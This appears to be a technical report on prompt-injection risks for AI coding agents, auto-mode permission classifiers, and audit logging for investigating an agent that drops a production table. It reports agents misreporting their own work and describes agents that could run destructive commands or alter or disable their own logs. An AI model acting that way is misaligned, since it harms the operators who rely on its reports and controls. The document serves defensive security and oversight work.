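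GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to attack, so the effect of its protections is easier to see. The attack success rate was 19.03 percent with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Part of that difference may come from the sandbox that Auto-review works with. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and the test did not include newer Claude models, such as Opus 5.5.

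When the results came out, Willison wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported that the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger had got an agent in auto mode to run an attacker's code.

### Designs that separate instructions from data

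Probes and classifiers have to recognise something harmful. A company can instead limit what untrusted text can cause, whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack. One way is to remove the agent's more dangerous powers as soon as it reads such text. At the booking company, the harness could block the agent from changing production or contacting outside servers once it opens the visitors' log. The agent could still diagnose the fault, but something else would have to repair it.

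If a second agent makes the repair, the first should not send it a written diagnosis, because the diagnosis could contain the attacker's instructions. The harness could instead restrict the first agent's message to a choice from a fixed list, such as "add an index" or "restart the search service". A false log entry might still lead the first agent to the wrong choice, but it could not add an option to the list.

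This arrangement is inconvenient for operations work because almost every task begins with reading a log. The agent would lose its powers in the first minute, except on jobs that need no investigation. Replacing visitors' text with labels, as AIOpsShield does, could let the agent keep its powers longer.

Another design fixes the agent's permissions before it reads anything. *Ajar* describes AC4A, a system in which a model writes the permissions for a task once, before it proposes any action. The system checks every later action against those permissions, so nothing the agent reads afterwards can extend them. However, the model has to predict what the task will need. At the booking company, it would have to decide whether the agent may change the database before anyone knows that the database is the problem.

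Yang and colleagues mention a design called intent contracts, in which the model that plans the work cannot call tools directly. It describes the actions to take, and a separate, trusted model checks the description and turns it into tool calls. The protection depends on the trusted model's judgement, much as auto mode depends on its classifier.

A less drastic option is to give the agent better information about its sources. *SudoBench* (2026) tested whether models benefit from being told where a piece of text came from and what the model is allowed to do. Source information made Claude Sonnet 4.6 safer by 17.8 percentage points on one group of injection tasks, but less safe by 26.7 points on another, in which the model had to check the limits of its authority. Information about those limits made it safer by 51.1 points on confused deputy tasks. Source labels may therefore give a model false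 confidence when the source is legitimate but the request exceeds what is allowed.

False evidence in a log can still mislead an agent under any of these designs. The designs limit the damage to what the company permits, so the company still has to choose those permissions carefully. Willison drew a similar conclusion from the August results and wants to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

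### Current default settings

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan and through every cloud provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

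If the user has already chosen a different default, Claude Code keeps it, and administrators can switch auto mode off. Sessions start in Manual mode if the organisation has Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, or if auto mode doesn't support the model.

A person is still the default reviewer in Codex, according to OpenAI's documentation. Desktop app users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it, and in its permissions guide, OpenAI recommends starting with human approval for most tasks.

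Since version 2.1.302, unattended Claude Code runs start in Manual mode unless the company chooses another mode. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or program has approved it in advance. An agent that the booking company runs overnight could then read the logs but not restart the server. To let it do more, an engineer must turn on auto mode or write allow rules, and a hasty rule allowing an interpreter would remove most of the protection.

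## What audit transcripts can and cannot show

If an agent deletes the wrong table overnight, an engineer has to work out what happened from whatever records exist. The most important is the transcript, the stored record of the agent's session.

To explain a bad command, an investigator needs the text the model received: the user's exact words, the tool descriptions and every tool result. She also needs the exact command, the account and credential it ran under, who or what approved it, and the change it made. The tool descriptions must be the versions the model received, because a server can change them at any time.

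### What agents and cloud services store by default

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the developer's computer. Anthropic says the transcript contains anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text, but does not mention tool descriptions. By default, Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days.

A company can also have Claude Code send events to a central server through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logs and measurements. This export is off until someone configures it, and even then it omits most of the text to protect privacy. Cloud providers keep separate logs of what happens in a customer's account. The table compares what the two contain by default.

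| Record | Claude Code's exported events | Cloud provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | Only their length | None |
| Tool descriptions | None | None |
| Tool results | Only their size | None |
| Exact command | Only the kind of tool, such as the shell | Requests to create, change or delete cloud resources |
| Identity | The developer's Claude account | The cloud account that made the request |
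| Approval | Yes or no, and whether a person, a program or a setting decided | None |
| Change made | Only whether the tool succeeded | Changes to a whole database, but not to the tables inside it |

Further settings add the prompts, commands and tool output. A company can also store the raw requests that Claude Code sends to the model, which are the only place tool descriptions appear. Requests stored inside the events are each cut off at 60 KB by default. Because a request contains the whole conversation as well as the tool list, it may exceed that limit, so an investigator would want each request saved in full as a file, which is the other storage option.

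The approval event shows whether a person answered a prompt. But the label "config" can refer to company policy, the user's own rules, the permission mode or an approval from earlier in the session, and the event does not show which one applied. The engineer may learn that a setting let the command through without learning which setting to change.

Codex has similar defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its export is off by default and hides the text of prompts unless someone chooses to include it. When turned on, the export records whether a person or the configuration approved each action, along with a snippet of the output. If Codex runs without network access, the export can't reach the company's server.

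AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a free, immutable record of the past 90 days of management events. These events include the deletion of a whole database, such as the one Grigorev lost. Dropping one table inside a running database is not a management event, because the command goes to the database itself. Customers have to set up a trail to get a fuller record, and some of the added events cost extra.

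On Google Cloud, an extension called pgAudit can record the commands that a PostgreSQL database receives. Its entries arrive as Data Access logs, which are off by default for everything except one data analysis service, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. Cloudaware, a compliance company, notes that the setting for pgAudit is also off by default. If a company wants a record of the commands that led to the loss of a table, it has to turn on both beforehand.

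### A deleted table

Suppose the booking company's engineer leaves an agent running overnight with the request "clean up after the load test". In the morning, the reservations table is missing from the production database, and the database's log contains a command that dropped it at 02:40.

When an agent drops a production table, the database log could contain the same command in three different cases. The agent may have read a customer's ticket in which somebody had planted advice to drop and rebuild the table. It may have called a tool that was described as resetting the test database but was connected to production. Or it may have dropped the table itself because it believed it was on staging, when the engineer had left a connection to production open.

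| Record | What it could reveal | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | Whether the request named a table or a database | Whether the agent exceeded the request |
| Tool descriptions from that night | A false promise to reset only the test database | Whether the description was false then or has changed since |
| Tool results | A ticket that recommends dropping the table | Whether an outsider's text reached the agent |
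| Exact command and connection | A command that went to production because of a leftover connection | Whether the agent named production or a setting sent the command there |
| Identity and credential | The agent's account or the tool's account | Whether the agent, the tool or a colleague dropped the table |
| Approval | A person, a classifier or an allow rule | Which control failed to stop the command |
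| Change made | The time of the deletion and what it removed | Whether this command caused the loss, and what to restore |

Tool results and tool descriptions are the most useful parts of a transcript for telling the three explanations apart. If a ticket contains a recommendation to drop the table and the agent drops it a minute later, a planted instruction is the most likely cause. If the agent's last action was a call to the reset tool, and the tool's description mentioned only the test database, the description probably misled the agent.

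A misread environment may leave no suspicious text in the transcript, so the engineer has to diagnose it partly by ruling out prompt injection and polluted tool descriptions. She can do this only if she has everything the agent read, since a missing tool result might have contained the planted ticket. The explanations can also overlap, since an attacker could cause the misreading by planting a note that says the production server is a staging copy.

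In their study of real coding sessions, Tang and colleagues found that their language model sometimes attributed failures to the agent based on project files or tool calls that were missing from the log. This was one of two recurring errors that led them to add a second check, which rejected 46 percent of the reported failures.

### Causes and explanations

A complete transcript can show that an agent read a ticket before it dropped a table, but not that the ticket was the cause. To test that, an engineer could use a copy of the system to rerun the session from the point where the agent read the ticket, several times with the ticket and several times without it. If the agent dropped the table in eight of ten runs with the ticket and in none without it, the ticket would almost certainly be the cause. The test requires the full context and the same version of the model, which the provider may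 have withdrawn.

Asking the agent why it acted is quicker than reading its recorded actions, but the answer is weaker evidence because the model writes it after learning of the loss. Tang and colleagues found that agents had misreported their own work in 22.58 percent of the cases where developers objected to something.

A message written before the command, such as "now clearing the staging copy", is better evidence of what the agent believed than a later one, because the outcome couldn't have influenced it. It doesn't show where the command went, so the engineer also needs the recorded connection and the database's own log. Claude Code's stored requests don't contain the model's full reasoning, because Anthropic always removes it.

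### A record at every transfer

A log of tool calls leaves out what happens to the text between calls. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, proposed in November that the harness should write a record whenever it moves information into or out of the agent's context, its memory or the system it works on. They call these movements state transfers and distinguish eight of them:

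- reading a tool result
- assembling the context, including instruction files and tool descriptions
- shortening the context to a summary
- writing to long-term memory
- merging memories
- taking an action
- undoing earlier changes
- passing a task to another agent

A transcript that includes the summary of earlier context shows which of the user's limits the summary kept. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept 17 percent of users' constraints on average. If the engineer had written "stay off production" and the summary omitted it, a transcript of her words alone would make the agent appear to have ignored an instruction that was no longer in its context.

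Each record includes the time, who or what acted, the approval in force and how often the agent has already used that approval. The count can show that an agent retried a task after a crash and ran a dangerous command twice on one approval. The record also includes a source label and a hash for each piece of text, the same kind of hash used to pin tool descriptions. An investigator can use these to trace the drop command back to the ticket. The harness has to attach the source labels itself, because an attacker can write a false source into the ticket.

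Shah and Kathrotia tested the design in 240 controlled runs, half of which contained one of six kinds of fault. With the full records, they could trace the fault to the exact step in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs. The figure was 10.8 percent with a standard OpenTelemetry format and 16.7 percent with a log of tool calls. When they kept their own records but removed the links between pieces of text, the figure was 48.3 percent.

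These results show that the faults can be traced if the harness records the right data. But the researchers chose faults that occur at the transfers their records cover, and they did not test live agents on production systems. The six kinds of fault included planted instructions but no false tool description or mistaken environment. For a false description, the record would prove which text the agent received, but someone would still have to compare that text with the tool's code.

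### Verifiable records of what changed

The engineer also needs a record of the system that doesn't depend on the agent's session. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, proposed a format for this in August. In place of a line of prose, the software writes a short structured record each time something changes, for example when a service goes from "ready" to "degraded". It signs the records in batches and links each batch to the one before:

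hᵢ = H(batchᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash of batch i. If someone alters or removes an old batch, the hash stored in the next batch no longer matches. Someone could still delete the newest batches and leave a shorter chain that looks valid, so the program that collects the records regularly saves a signed note of the latest batch somewhere else.

He and Yu altered, removed or cut off stored records in 500 trials, and the verification program detected every change. They also asked 60 questions about whether a healthy service had suffered a fault. With the new records, the system correctly confirmed all 60 times that it had no fault on record. Agents that used ordinary logs wrongly suspected the healthy service 26.7 percent of the time. In another 30 trials, they simulated lost network traffic, and the system reported each time that its records were incomplete.

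An investigator needs this kind of assurance to rule out a cause, but it covers only what the software was set up to observe. A program that doesn't write such records can change the system without appearing in them, and someone who steals a signing key can sign false records. Verification also can't detect the deletion of batches newer than the latest saved note.

The rest of the evaluation used 120 faults, such as crashes and slow connections, on two test systems, with models from 2024. None of the faults was a harmful command from an agent. A record can include a reference to the task that triggered the change. That reference would connect the dropped table to the agent's session, but He and Yu don't report testing this. Neither paper tests session records and system records together.

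### Storage and identity

Both designs need storage that the agent can't alter. Claude Code's local transcripts don't meet this condition, because they are unencrypted files protected only by the operating system's file permissions. An agent with unrestricted shell access under the developer's account could change or delete them.

Sending events to another server as they occur avoids this problem, provided the agent can't turn off the export. Anthropic lets administrators fix the destination, but unless they also lock the setting that turns on the export, a settings file inside a project can turn it off. An attacker who gets a change to that file accepted into the project could then stop the logging, and so could an agent that edits the file.

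The engineer then has to match the agent's session with the database's log. Claude Code's events normally include the developer's identity. If the agent also uses the developer's database account, neither log shows whether the developer or the agent dropped the table. A separate database account for the agent removes most of this doubt, and it can be the same account with narrow permissions that limits the damage.

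Matching the logs also reveals commands that the transcript doesn't show. If the agent ran a script from the project, the transcript might show only the script's name, while the database log shows the drop command. A logged command under the agent's account that matches no session would suggest that someone else has the credential. Salomon and colleagues compared the agents' settings, session records and the database's query logs to establish that agents had done no harm by dropping the two scratch tables.

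### Secrets, retention and cost

A transcript that includes everything the agent read may also include passwords. If the agent prints a settings file, any password in it ends up in Claude Code's transcript as plain text. Copying the transcript to a central server then gives more people access to the password.

The company has to remove secrets before it signs or links the records, since a later edit would break the chain. In He and Yu's design, the software that writes the records removes them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, so that an outsider can't recover the identifiers by guessing. They also suggest using an encrypted or restricted store for any full text that reviewers need. Removing too much destroys evidence. For example, a privacy filter that deletes every customer's message would also delete the planted ticket.

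Keeping transcripts for thirty days may not be long enough, because some agents keep notes between sessions. An attacker's instruction can survive in a note after the harness has deleted the session in which the agent read it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the session text for as long as any memory that came from it.

The records take little space. They averaged 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, so a session with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte, plus the full text. Screenshots could raise this to gigabytes. Logs of the running system can cost more because there are so many events. He and Yu estimate that collecting 100 million events a day would cost $769 a month in a common text format and $28 in theirs.

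### Alerts, recovery, causes and rules

A live alert helps only while someone can still act on the problem. No one reading a log could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, but an alert might have led someone to start the recovery that evening. Claude Code exports the events, but a company using it needs its own tools to check them for anything suspicious.

Incomplete logs also cause false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which a rule-based monitor checked existing agent logs. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs, because the logs lacked the approvals and times that would have shown the actions were legitimate.

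*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a second AI agent helps investigate such alerts. When security software flags something Codex did, this agent reads the original request, the approvals and the tool results, then passes its analysis to the security team. This helps the team distinguish expected behaviour and mistakes from real threats. But the second agent may also read the text that misled Codex. In He and Yu's tests, instructions planted in ordinary structured logs misled a 2024 model in 31 of 50 attempts. All 50 attempts failed when the logs used He and Yu's own format, which stores such text separately. A person should therefore check the original records before accepting that a serious alert was harmless.

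For recovery, the time and extent of the damage matter more than the cause. Once the engineer knows that the table disappeared at 02:40, she can restore the 02:00 backup and look for the bookings made in those forty minutes. The transcript can't replace the backup, because the drop command contains the table's name but not its rows.

She can wait to look for the cause until the site works again, as long as she saves the transcript and keeps the agent away from production in the meantime. If she restarts the agent with the same ticket, tools and connection, it may drop the restored table.

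To improve its rules, a company needs records from many sessions, including ones where nothing went wrong. OpenAI uses its Codex logs to see how often the network limits block or interrupt work and where the settings still need adjusting. Salomon and colleagues point out that a record of a dangerous command doesn't show how long the agent had the access that made it possible. The company should therefore keep dated copies of its agents' settings and permission rules. The engineer could then look for the rule that allowed the drop command, find out how long it had been in force and check which other agents still have it.
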